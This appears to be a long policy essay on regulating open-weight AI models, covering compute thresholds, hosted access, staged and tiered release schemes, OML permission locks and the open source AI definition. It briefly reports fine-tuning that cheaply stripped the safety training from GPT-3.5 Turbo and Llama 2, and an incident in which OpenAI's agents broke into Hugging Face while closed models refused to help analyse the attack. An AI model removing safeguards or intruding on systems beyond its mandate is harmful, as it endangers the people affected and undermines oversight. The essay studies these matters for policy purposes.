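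In 2023 Hacker chose the threshold to cover chatbots like GPT-3.5. In 2026 it would ban the open release of nearly every model that competes with the leading closed ones, along with many much weaker models. A public consortium like the Swiss one, which published its data and training code as well as its weights, would have to stop publishing weights once its models exceeded 11 billion parameters when trained on that amount of text.

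Compute is a rough proxy for danger because developers keep getting more out of each operation. In an early example from *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B outperformed ChatGPT-3.5 when it was published in December 2023 but was below the Act's threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations might have caught Mixtral, but a more efficient successor could fall below that too. Meanwhile, an old model stays above the threshold even after smaller models have overtaken it.

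The measure also doesn't reflect what a model learned. Harris would set a limit of 10^26 operations for general models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small model that knows a great deal about viruses may be more dangerous than a large general one. A regulator also can't check the operation count from the published file, because they can count the model's weights but can't tell how many tokens the developer trained it on.

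Hacker treated 10^25 as a default threshold for classifying models, and a default can have exceptions. Officials could defensibly use 10^24 as a first filter to choose which models to test before release. But Hacker suggests using it to decide which models nobody may download, and it is too crude for that.

### What a working protocol has to settle

Besides a number and the words "hosted access," a protocol has to specify who gets an account, what they may do with the model, and what happens when things go wrong. Hacker addressed some of this in his December statement, mostly in passages about other subjects.

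| Part of the protocol | What it has to decide | Hacker in December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks | Who may use the model, and what proof they must give | Vetting for researchers; nothing specific for other users |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Whether customers may retrain the model, and on what data | No limits; he would spare businesses that only fine-tune the duties of model developers |
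| Logging | What the provider records, for how long, and who may read it | Nothing specific; outsiders would flag illegal outputs |
| Appeal | Who reviews a refusal or a closed account | Nothing specific |
| Withdrawal | When a provider must close an account or retire a model | Hosting makes it possible; he names no trigger |

The gap on fine-tuning is the most serious, because Qi and colleagues stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. Hacker names GPT-3.5 as one of the models large enough to show systemic risks, so a rule that only required such models to stay on a server would not prevent this. A protocol would have to make providers screen the training examples and test the altered model before the customer can use it. These checks would block some harmless customers, such as a security firm whose training examples look like attacks.

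To deal with illegal output, Hacker would borrow from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Registered organisations such as NGOs would report illegal content, and the provider would have to act quickly. This fits his preference for hosting, because there is no provider to notify when a model runs on a stranger's laptop. The Act also lets people complain when a platform suspends their accounts, and a protocol for AI could copy that.

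At the January briefing, Hacker criticised the Act for giving general-purpose models already on the market 24 months to comply instead of 12. He said product safety law normally applies to existing products too. On that principle, his limit on downloads would cover old models as well as new ones. A regulator could order websites to remove them, but couldn't recover the copies people already have.

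The best-developed part of his proposal is access for researchers, and here too he starts from the Digital Services Act. Article 40 lets researchers apply to a national authority for access to the data of very large platforms. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Hacker wanted a similar right of access to general-purpose models, so that outsiders could check the companies' own stress tests and benchmark results, and monitoring would not depend entirely on the providers and short-staffed authorities.

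Article 40 gives access to data, not to models. Researchers can rerun a benchmark through an API, ideally one with generous usage limits and a model version that stays fixed during the study. To record or alter what happens inside the model, they need the weights or special tools on the provider's servers. Hacker's right of access would let researchers do much more if it included this second kind of access, but he doesn't say which kind he means.

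Harris also borrows Article 40, but would have vetted researchers and civil society groups test a model earlier, after the developer registers it and before the government approves its release. If a model might produce highly dangerous biological or chemical weapons, he would limit even their access and block the release. Testing before release is safer, since researchers who find a problem afterward can't prevent it.

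Ommer's main legal worry is about research. He welcomed the Act's exemption for research and said that excluding work because of a model's size would have raised fairly serious problems under the German constitution, which protects freedom of research. Hacker's rule would let a university train any model, so the conflict arises when the university wants to publish one. In December Hacker pointed out that academics commonly put their models in public repositories so that others can verify the findings, and he asked lawmakers to clarify how the exemption treats this. If the exemption covers publication, a university may publicly release models that a company would have to keep on a server. If it doesn't, other researchers can verify the work only as far as the university's server allows.

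### The price of a European rule

Hacker compares Europe's dependence on foreign AI with its dependence on foreign oil and gas, and proposes billions of euros in public funding to address his worries about AI. But hosted access makes the dependence more immediate, because customers can use a model only as long as its provider allows it. LAION's *Open letter to EU Parliament* argued that Europeans could use open models to build AI they oversee, train and host themselves, and warned that Europe could otherwise end up only consuming technology it has no say over.

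In reply to this kind of argument, CFG says that uncritically adopting Chinese open models just swaps one dependency for another. That is partly right, because a company that uses DeepSeek's weights depends on DeepSeek for the next version. But DeepSeek can't switch off the copy the company already has, while a provider can cut off a hosted customer at any time. Hacker's rule would remove the option that leaves the company less dependent.

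A European rule would also bind European developers more tightly than anyone else. CEPS (2026) notes that enforcing the Act depends on the developer being subject to European jurisdiction, which DeepSeek and Qwen are not. After DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, and CEPS takes this as proof of how hard it is to enforce rules abroad. Italy quickly banned the app, but that doesn't remove the weights from the internet.

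Hacker gave a partial answer at the briefing. The Act applies to AI used in the EU wherever it comes from, and authorities can fine a foreign company or exclude it from the market. They could also act against a German bank that runs a forbidden model. But these penalties are unlikely to deter the people Hacker is worried about, who want to make malware or poison gas. The most damaging objection to his proposal as a purely European measure is that it would restrict law-abiding users and Mistral while the weights he considers dangerous stayed online. This objection would be much weaker if the United States and China took part.

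Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* raises a similar problem with Anthropic's more recent position. The law firm finds Anthropic's concerns about cyber attacks credible, but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities. It prefers rules based on what a model can do.

### Law and Krier's test for danger

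Harry Law and Sebastien Krier of Google DeepMind proposed something close to that in September 2023, three months before the deal on the Act. In *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act*, a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they objected that a June draft would impose heavy liabilities on some developers of open models, which could concentrate power in a few large companies.

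They argue that access need not be all or nothing. Using a distinction others had made, they separate wide use of a model from the spread of its weights, since many people can use a model whose weights only its developer holds. Hacker's hosted access depends on the same distinction, but he would apply it to every model above a certain size, while they would leave the open models of 2023 unrestricted. Under their proposal, regulators would start building the means to test for clearly defined dangerous capabilities, and developers would reconsider a release only if a model showed alarming ones. For other cases they favour structured access, which lets researchers check a developer's claims under agreed conditions.

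A test for help with biological weapons avoids the main defect of Hacker's line because it measures what people are worried about. It is also more lenient toward the open models people already use. Law and Krier admit that transparency rules probably can't stop dangerous models from spreading, and may sometimes be counterproductive.

The weakness is in their condition that a model be "demonstrably" more dangerous. A developer can test only the model it has at the time, but after publication other people can fine-tune it, connect it to other software and find better ways of prompting it. The developer has to predict what they will achieve, and a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers gave up too early. The provider of a hosted model can correct the error when somebody discovers it, but a developer that has published the weights can't, so a policy of restricting only proven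 dangers fails when the proof comes after release. To make their approach safe, evaluators would need to fine-tune the model before release, as a determined attacker would, and leave a margin for what they missed.

Law and Krier expected the balance to shift within a few years, as models began to pose risks in biology or cybersecurity. It has shifted at least in cybersecurity, judging by Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview. Law and Krier's policy would therefore now restrict some open releases, though they don't say what level of danger would trigger this or who would decide.

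### Harris and the rule without exemptions

Harris wanted governments to act at once. He called open-weight models "unsecured" and argued that they are nearly always the best choice for people with bad intentions, since nobody monitors them, limits how much they produce, or fixes them after release. He cited GPT-4chan, which its maker trained to imitate hate speech from the forum 4chan. Hugging Face eventually took it down, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still available elsewhere.

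Harris began by looking for rules specific to open models and decided that hardly any were necessary, because nearly every sensible rule also applies to closed models, though closed developers find it easier to comply. So he proposed the same registration, licensing, independent audits and liability for all developers, including liability for misuse they could reasonably foresee. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, would also carry some liability. Companies selling AI chips and cloud services would have to check who their customers are, as banks do. He accepts tiers and would allow open release of models that developers can show to be safe from harmful repurposing.

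His tiers start much lower than they appear to, because a model counts as higher risk if it meets any one of several criteria, which he offered as examples for a standards body to adjust. One is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times Hacker's line, but another is more than 10 billion weights. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under Hacker's line. A third is a training cost above $100,000. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100,000 buys about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, a fourteenth of Hacker's line, so the 10^26 criterion would rarely decide whether a model counts as higher risk.

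Harris would also pause all new open releases until people could no longer remove a model's safety features with significantly less effort or money than it takes to train a similar model from scratch. This standard is clear, and it is sensible because releasing a model gives attackers little if removing its safeguards is as hard as building a similar one. But Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20, and fine-tuning removed Llama 2's as well. Harris puts the cost of training a highly capable model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If removing an open model's safeguards costs about as much as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even a model that cost only $10 million to train cost about 50 million times as much to build as to strip. The pause would last until somebody invented safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and until then a rule that treats all developers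 alike would effectively ban open weights.

AI Frontiers makes a related complaint about bills in the US Congress that would allow open release only for low-risk frontier models. These bills would make it a crime to upload or even download some models. Harris doesn't propose punishing people for downloading them, but he would ban distributing unregistered models above his thresholds, and the registration requirement would apply retroactively.

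He could reply that product law doesn't exempt a manufacturer that can't make a car with working brakes just because cheap cars help the poor. The comparison holds for a model that would give thousands of people the means to attack a power grid. It fits less well for much of what Harris lists, such as hate speech, scams and fake pornography, because models that do these things were already in circulation when he wrote. A pause on new releases would not have removed Llama 2 Uncensored or GPT-4chan.

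## Release schemes between open and closed

Harris and Krier disagreed in 2023 about the rules for open models, but that year both contributed to a working group on the options between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the group for six months, with interviews, a survey and closed meetings for people from AI companies, universities and other think tanks. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) presents the result as a scale with seven levels of access and rates six risks at each level.

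### The seven levels

Two of the six risks are malicious use and a "race to the bottom", in which AI companies skimp on safety to keep up with one another. Brammer rates them as follows:

| Level | What outsiders get | Race to the bottom | Malicious use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Low | Low |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical paper about the model | Medium | Low |
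| 2. Query API | Answers from a hosted model | Low | Low to medium |
| 3. Modular API | Answers, and some insight into the model's components or training | Medium | Medium |
| 4. Gated download | Files, after they apply or register | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| 5. Open download | Files, with some components held back | High | Medium to high |
| 6. Fully open | Every component | High | High |

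Levels 2 and 3 both give hosted access. At level 2, users see only the model's answers. Level 3 suits researchers, who can also examine some of the model's components or learn how the developer trained it, but the developer still records what they do and doesn't let them alter the model.

The race rating is lower at level 2 than at level 1 because rivals may learn more about how to build a model from a technical paper than from the model's answers. It is highest once anyone can download a model, since every company then has to beat the best model available for free. Three of the other risks also rise with access: abilities the developer didn't foresee, failure to follow the rules, and people losing control of AI systems. The risk of reinforcing bias rises at some levels and falls at others.

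These ratings are based on a group of experts' judgement rather than measurement, and they leave out the benefits of access, so a developer can't use the scale to decide which level to choose. The evidence for the top rating on malicious use also fits a lower level better. Brammer cites the badLlama experiment, in which researchers removed the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200, using only its weights. But Llama 2 wasn't fully open, because Meta didn't release its training data and attached a licence. This suggests that the biggest jump in misuse comes between levels 3 and 4, when users first get a copy they can alter. Going from level 5 to 6 mainly adds the training data and code, which are most useful to people who can afford to train a large model again.

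### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Inkling

Brammer's scale doesn't cover the timing of a release, which was OpenAI's main tool when it released GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version with 124 million weights. It then published larger versions in steps, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion weights. From May it also gave selected research organisations the larger versions, including the full model, before the public got them. Researchers therefore had time to study how the smaller versions worked and what risks they posed, and OpenAI grew more confident that it could publish the rest.

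A developer can halt a staged release but can't undo the stages it has completed. The method also assumes that developers can learn enough about a large model from a small one, which is doubtful if the dangerous abilities appear only at the larger size. The developer needs a lead over competitors too. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models trail the leading closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If a developer took nine months over its stages today, somebody else might publish an equally capable model before it finished.

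Some newer schemes widen access to a model in stages instead of releasing progressively larger models. Thinking Machines, the American company that makes the open-weight Inkling models, describes its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It would first let people who defend computer systems query a new model to find and repair weaknesses, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The general public would use it under monitoring. The company would release the weights last, if at all.

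The IST scale has no separate level for hosted fine-tuning, which lets users do more, both good and harmful, than ordinary hosted access does. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this form of access.

Access is supposed to widen only when the evidence supports it, but the company admits it hasn't yet worked out what evidence justifies moving to the next stage or what should stop the process. It did describe how Inkling was tested before release. Its own staff tested the model for dangerous abilities and other harms, and four outside organisations probed it. The company also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested those. This last test matters most for open weights, since anyone can remove their safeguards.

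All three kinds of test suggested that Inkling was no more dangerous than open-weight models people could already download, so the company released it. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2025 about gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard keeps shifting, because each developer compares its model with whatever is already available, and its own release then becomes part of the comparison for the next developer. If each release is slightly riskier than the last, the increases could add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once.

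### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes common standards to replace these private judgements. By then, Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological and other weapons, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, an open-weight model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure what Anthropic tested for, but one company was treating its model as potentially dangerous while another gave away a model of similar general ability with few restrictions.

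The scheme begins with evaluators testing a model against specific threats, such as an attempt to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The developer could then present the results in a safety case, a format the UK AI Security Institute uses to organise claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. If a developer claimed, for example, that its model helps a biology student no more than a textbook does, even after hostile fine-tuning, it would have to show trials in which students tried both. The absence of a disaster so far wouldn't count as evidence of safety.

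Public safety institutes would set the thresholds and the test methods. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would work with the institutes continuously, as scientists already do on the advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A government could also pair its institute with its intelligence agencies, so that evaluators could use classified information without publishing it. Formal international standards would be better, but Özcan and her colleagues think they take too long to write.

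The developer would then release most models to everyone as open weights. If a model exceeded the safety thresholds but was clearly useful for science, the developer could let verified researchers download it. They would have to meet security standards, as applicants for UK Biobank's health data must. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated system that doesn't give them the weights. If the developer couldn't release a model safely in any of these ways, it would have to keep the model private.

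*Beyond the Binary* gives no score at which a model would move from one tier to another. The scheme's effect therefore depends on thresholds that the institutes would still have to choose, and experts may well disagree about them. In 2025 reports, the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, both concluded that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for designing things like proteins and saw less urgency, whereas RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level. An institute might keep monitoring if it followed advice like the National Academies', but restrict releases now if it followed advice like RAND's.

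A model can become eligible for a more open tier as safeguards improve. Some researchers are trying to make weights resistant to harmful retraining or to remove dangerous knowledge from them, but these methods are at an early stage. A developer can later restrict access by closing a sandbox, but it cannot take back weights that verified users have downloaded.

Özcan and her colleagues accept that some models may become too capable to release safely at any tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They think withholding such models may be the safest course, especially if many governments agree to it.

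### Sharing inside a supervised group

These schemes let a developer keep its model to itself. Under an alternative idea known as regulated source, members of a supervised group would have to share their code and other knowledge with one another. A publicly accountable regulator would publish the criteria for joining, and every organisation that met them could join. The regulator would limit what members could do with the shared code and knowledge, and nobody outside the group would get access.

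Requiring companies in a regulated group to share their discoveries with each other is meant to make racing less rewarding, because a company gains little by rushing ahead if its rivals get the results. Bostrom worried that openness makes races closer and tempts developers to skip safety work. Members of this group would be very close competitors, but unlike the developers Bostrom described, they would have a regulator that could require them all to do the safety work.

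The proposed regulator is based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but has no power to share out technology that private companies have developed. It is therefore no precedent for the most unusual part of the idea. Critics say that the result would be close to nationalisation and more centralised than closed development, because today anyone may build a model without asking permission. One answer is that more organisations would have the leading technology than do now, but that would be true only if organisations other than the largest companies could meet the criteria. The scheme would also give companies less reason to spend billions on a model, since their competitors would get it too.

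### Weights that need the owner's permission

In *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) propose a model that anyone could download but that would work properly only with its owner's permission. They call this OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Several of them are at the Sentient Foundation, which supports community-built AI. Payment is a large part of their case. They point out that DeepSeek depends on money from its parent company's hedge fund, an arrangement few other developers could copy. With OML, an owner could charge for each use of a model running on somebody else's computer.

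Suppose a user has downloaded such a model and wants to ask it a question, *x*. Her software computes a code, *h*(*x*), from the question and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it combines the code with a secret key, *k*, and returns a permission token, *p* = σ(*h*(*x*), *k*). The user's computer then gives the model both the question and the token.

With a valid token, the model should give nearly the same answer as the original, but with a made-up token or one from another question, the answer should be useless. The lock should also add little to the running time, which Cheng and colleagues limit to 1 + ε times the original model's. If ε is 0.05, an answer that took ten seconds may take at most ten and a half.

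An OML lock has to withstand an attacker who can see all the weights and has bought many valid tokens. It must stop him from building a version that works as well without tokens, which is hard because he can train another model on the answers he has paid for, or try to fine-tune the locked model until it ignores the tokens. The lock would need to be much tougher than the safeguards that Qi and colleagues removed cheaply, or anyone could use the model without permission.

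Even if the lock holds, the owner has to choose between knowing what people ask and leaving their questions private. If the code *h*(*x*) is a hash, a scrambled value that doesn't reveal the question, the owner can't tell a request about nerve gas from one about cooking, so it can refuse particular users but not particular requests. If the code instead includes recognisable features of the question, the owner can refuse dangerous requests, but it also learns something about everyone else's questions. Cheng and colleagues allow for both kinds of code.

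OML gives users some of the advantages of open weights. Their data can stay on their own computers, and the owner can't secretly replace the model. But the owner can stop issuing tokens, and users need the owner's approval to fine-tune the model. In these respects OML is closer to hosted access than to open weights, and hardly anyone who insists on the four software freedoms would call it open source.

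### Open weights in exchange for antitrust protection

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a bargain between the US government and the leading AI companies. The companies want legal protection to cooperate against security threats, including foreign rivals that copy their models. In return, companies that accept it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks.

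The antitrust protection would be valuable. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down together while safety research caught up. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, such an agreement could look like competitors conspiring to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids, and existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

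Gupta and his colleagues worry mainly about China. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. American releases come irregularly, so developers have trouble planning around them. Americans also sometimes have good reason to use a Chinese model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model run on its own servers.

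The published models would have to be good enough to compete with the Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and not so good that they gave away the companies' most valuable work. The Manhattan Institute team thinks this is possible, but only within a narrow range. If open Chinese models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks, as the team's figures suggest, American weights published after a year would be behind the Chinese models. Weights published after three months would be ahead, but evaluators would have little time to test them, and attackers would get something better than they could previously download.

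The bargain could also give companies little reason to make their models pass the evaluation. If a company kept its antitrust protection when a model failed, it could keep the weights private and lose nothing. To avoid this, the government could require the company to publish a weaker model instead or lose the protection.

### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing

Anthropic proposes a condition on release but would not require anyone to publish anything. On 27 July 2026, three days after Microsoft published the industry letter, Amodei replied to accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban open weights to protect its business. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good.

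He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese open weights would not address his main concerns. The first is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do without publishing the weights. The second is that AI could be misused for cyber and biological attacks, or have aims its developers did not intend. Releasing the weights may make these risks worse, because nobody can then monitor or recall the model. But the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use wouldn't stop them.

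He proposed three measures instead: keeping powerful chips out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He admitted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

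Amodei agreed with the industry letter that open weights help competition and give customers more control. He doubted that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. For example, he thought a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas protecting the public from it would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

Testing restricts a model only if the rules specify what happens when it fails. The developer of a closed model could add filters or limit who uses it, but users could remove the filters from an open-weight model, so its developer might have to change the model's knowledge or withhold the weights. Amodei's position is therefore consistent with rejecting a ban on all open-weight models, but it could still prevent the release of the most dangerous ones. The number affected would depend on how the government defines "sufficiently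 capable".

People disagree about whether testing open models before release makes sense. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the voluntary review system the US government completed in August 2026 excludes them. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that any reason to supervise the safety controls on closed models also applies to open ones. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argued the opposite, on the grounds that the developer of a closed model controls the version that evaluators test, while an open-weight model changes after publication as other people work on it. That is a good reason not to rely on a test of the published version, but it doesn't justify skipping tests, since evaluators can strip the safeguards themselves, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

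Several sources have raised accusations of self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quoted critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, who warned that scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture and protect the largest companies from competition. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* objected that Amodei's remedies favour whoever already has the computing power. The commentary *Cui Bono* points out that chip controls and action against distillation protect companies' spending on training leading models.

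Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this was never his goal and he opposes the ban. This is a fair answer on the ban, but it doesn't fully answer the accusation about his other measures. Stopping distillation would directly protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals. The case on testing is more mixed. The exemption would spare most small developers, but a developer of open weights would have to show that its model is safe without safeguards, while Anthropic could point to the safeguards on its own servers. Testing would therefore probably restrict open developers more, and though the safety reason for this is sound, it also suits Anthropic's business. Anthropic's opponents have interests too, including OpenAI, which signed a letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models.

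### The schemes compared

The schemes differ most in what the developer can still do after it has given people access.

| Scheme | Who gets what | Condition | Can the developer withdraw access? | What recipients can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2's staged release | Everyone, smaller versions first; selected research organisations got the larger ones early | Time for study between versions | No, only delay the next version | Run, study and alter each published version |
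| Thinking Machines' stages | Defenders and researchers first, then the public; perhaps weights at the end | Enough evidence for each step | Yes, until it publishes the weights | Query the model or fine-tune it on the provider's servers; alter it freely once the weights are out |
| *Beyond the Binary*: verified download | Approved researchers get the weights | Thresholds exceeded, but clear scientific benefit | No, though it can refuse new applicants | Run, study and alter the model under security rules |
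| *Beyond the Binary*: sandbox | A wider group uses the model without its weights | Acceptance of the sandbox's limits | Yes | Experiment within those limits |
| Regulated source | Approved organisations get one another's code and knowledge | Meeting the regulator's standards | No; the regulator can expel a member, but the member keeps what it has learned | Use and adapt the technology within the regulator's limits |
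| OML | Everyone gets a locked model | The owner's permission for each question | Yes, by refusing tokens, if the lock holds | Run the model locally; fine-tune it with the owner's approval |
| Manhattan Institute's bargain | Everyone gets the weights, on a schedule | Independent evaluation | No | Run, study and alter the model, as far as the licence allows |
| Anthropic's mandatory testing | Whoever the developer chooses | Tests for all sufficiently capable models | Only if the developer hosts the model | Whatever the developer allows |

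## The view that open source is all or nothing

On one view, none of the restricted schemes would produce an open source model, however well they worked. Stefano Maffulli, who directed the Open Source Initiative (OSI) until October 2025, defended this view at two events in Amsterdam that year. He said the OSI has a threshold that a system either passes or doesn't, although some people describe openness as a spectrum. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives his comparison with Linux and BSD, two families of operating system that are both open source although their licences differ considerably.

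The threshold determines which models can be called open source, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) doesn't object to models that fall short of it. In 2026 the OSI supported calls for the United States to develop more open models and published a post called "Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better", according to its *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026).

### What the label saves people from doing

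A programmer who finds an open source component can use it at once, without writing to the author or checking the terms for a clause that excludes her employer. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that Pamela Chestek, a member of the OSI's board, calls this "frictionless adoption" and thinks it is the reason open source works. Her colleague Thierry Carrez didn't want to go back to the 1990s, when developers had to look up the licence of every piece of code before using it.

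Suppose a company assembles a product from 200 components, each with its own terms. One is free up to a million users, another up to a certain revenue, and a third excludes military customers. The company has to read all 200 sets of terms, and reread many of them when it grows or wins a military contract. Its customers may face the same limits. If all 200 components are open source, the company knows without reading the terms that it may use them.

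Some people still need to read the licence even when they know the software is open source. Copyleft licences, a kind of open source licence, require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms, and the terms of two copyleft licences can conflict when someone merges code released under them. But a company that only wants to run the software can usually ignore these conditions.

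Exceptions damage the label because people would have to read each licence to learn what it allows. Few people would object to a ban on building nerve gas, but if "open source" could mean "open source except for some users", a hospital would have to read the terms to find out whether it was excluded. Chestek accuses companies that write such licences of free-riding on the reputation of open source. Duane O'Brien, the Open Source Initiative's director since April 2026, wrote in its *Hello From The New Executive Director* that people spend less time working out their rights because they share one understanding of the term.

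This case is strongest when people combine many pieces of software. A company that builds its business on one large model can afford to have a lawyer read the licence. But developers also fine-tune and merge each other's models, and if each adds its own restrictions, the tenth developer in the chain has to comply with nine sets.

### The criteria for a licence

The Open Source Definition (OSD) states the promise as ten criteria. Seven of them matter for AI, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains the purpose of each.

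| Criterion | What a licence must allow | A model licence that would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Free redistribution | Anyone may sell or give away the software as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty | Hospitals may use the weights but not pass them on |
| 2. Source code | Recipients get the form in which a programmer would choose to edit the program | Disputed for AI |
| 3. Derived works | Anyone may modify the software and distribute the result on the same terms | No fine-tuning |
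| 5. Persons and groups | Everyone has the same rights | Researchers only |
| 6. Fields of endeavour | Any use, including business and genetic research | No surveillance |
| 7. Distribution of licence | Each later recipient gets the same rights without signing anything further | Every new user must register with the developer |
| 10. Technology neutrality | The licence works however people get the software | Valid only for people who click "I agree" on the download page |

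The remaining criteria let authors keep their original code distinct from other people's changes. They also forbid licences from tying rights to one product or restricting other software distributed with the licensed software.

The OSI's note on criterion 5 deals with laws that exclude people, such as US restrictions on exporting some software. An open-source licence may warn users about export law and remind them to obey it, but may not include the restrictions in its own terms. Somebody who broke export law would have to answer to the government, but wouldn't have broken the licence.

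### How the OSI adapted the criteria to AI

Criterion 2 was hard to apply to a trained model because people disagree about which part of it is the source code. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) spent more than two years on the question, consulted over 100 people from 27 countries, and released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. The definition requires that everyone have the four software freedoms without asking permission. It carries over most of the software criteria, so a licence that is limited to researchers or bans surveillance fails here too.

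The developer must also release the weights on OSI-approved terms. The OSI says "terms" because courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, so it isn't clear that a licence is the right legal tool. The developer must publish the code used to train and run the system, including the data-filtering programs and the training settings. Ordinary software developers never had to publish their compilers, because compilers are standard tools, but training code isn't standardised. Finally, the developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

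The same requirements apply to weights released alone. A developer that publishes only weights may have an open-weight model, but the weights don't qualify as "open source weights" under the OSAID.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

| Class of data | Example | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | An encyclopedia under a free licence | Share it |
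| Public | Web pages that anyone can read but not republish | Describe it and say where to find it |
| Obtainable | A newspaper archive for sale | Describe it and say where to get it |
| Unshareable | Patient records | Describe it in such detail that another hospital could build a dataset of the same structure from its own records |

This is slightly stricter than the definition, which asks for a list of the public data and where to find it but does not require the developer to share any of it. A developer following only the definition could reasonably publish a link to open data without keeping a copy, and the link might later stop working.

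### Whether developers must publish the training data

The OSI gives legal reasons for accepting a description of the training data instead of the data itself. Patients may let researchers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have them published. EU copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but not redistribute them. Copyright also varies between countries, and the OSI's example is the Italian state's copyright on Michelangelo's *David*. Very large datasets inevitably include some copyrighted work, and the OSI doesn't think a model should lose its open-source status when such work is discovered.

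The OSI also has practical reasons for not requiring developers to publish all their training data. Volunteers who analysed AI systems for the OSI decided that the code for training and processing data mattered more for modifying a system than the data did. The OSI adds that if open source models could use only publishable data, they would occupy a tiny niche while closed models trained on everything else.

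Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), had rejected this kind of release years earlier. He compared a training program to a compiler, with the training data as the source code and the trained model as the compiled program, so publishing a model without its data was like publishing a program without its source (Stallman, 2016). The OSI replies that people write source code, whereas a model acquires abilities in training that are often unpredictable and hard to explain.

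The FSF no longer relies on comparing weights to compiled code. In a 2023 post on a GNU mailing list, Stallman thought it wasn't crucial whether weights were data or compiled code. He argued that they should be under a free licence because they help control the system's behaviour. In 2025 slides for FOSDEM, a free software conference, the FSF accepted that the non-software parts of a machine learning system have no equivalent of source code. It still wanted training data to be free, so that users could retrain a system from scratch as well as adjust it.

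The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) announced the preliminary conclusion that a machine learning application is free only if its software, training data and related scripts are all free. FOSS Force, a news site about free software, quotes an FSF statement accepting that using a nonfree application could sometimes be just. So in the OSI's medical example, both organisations might approve of a hospital using the same diagnostic model, but they would disagree about what to call it.

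By 2026 the FSF hadn't finished its criteria. On the *Machine Learning Team* page of its Free Software Directory, it still evaluated only the software in machine learning applications and described the rest as work in progress. But in April that year, an FSF post again listed complete training inputs among the things users need to control their own computing.

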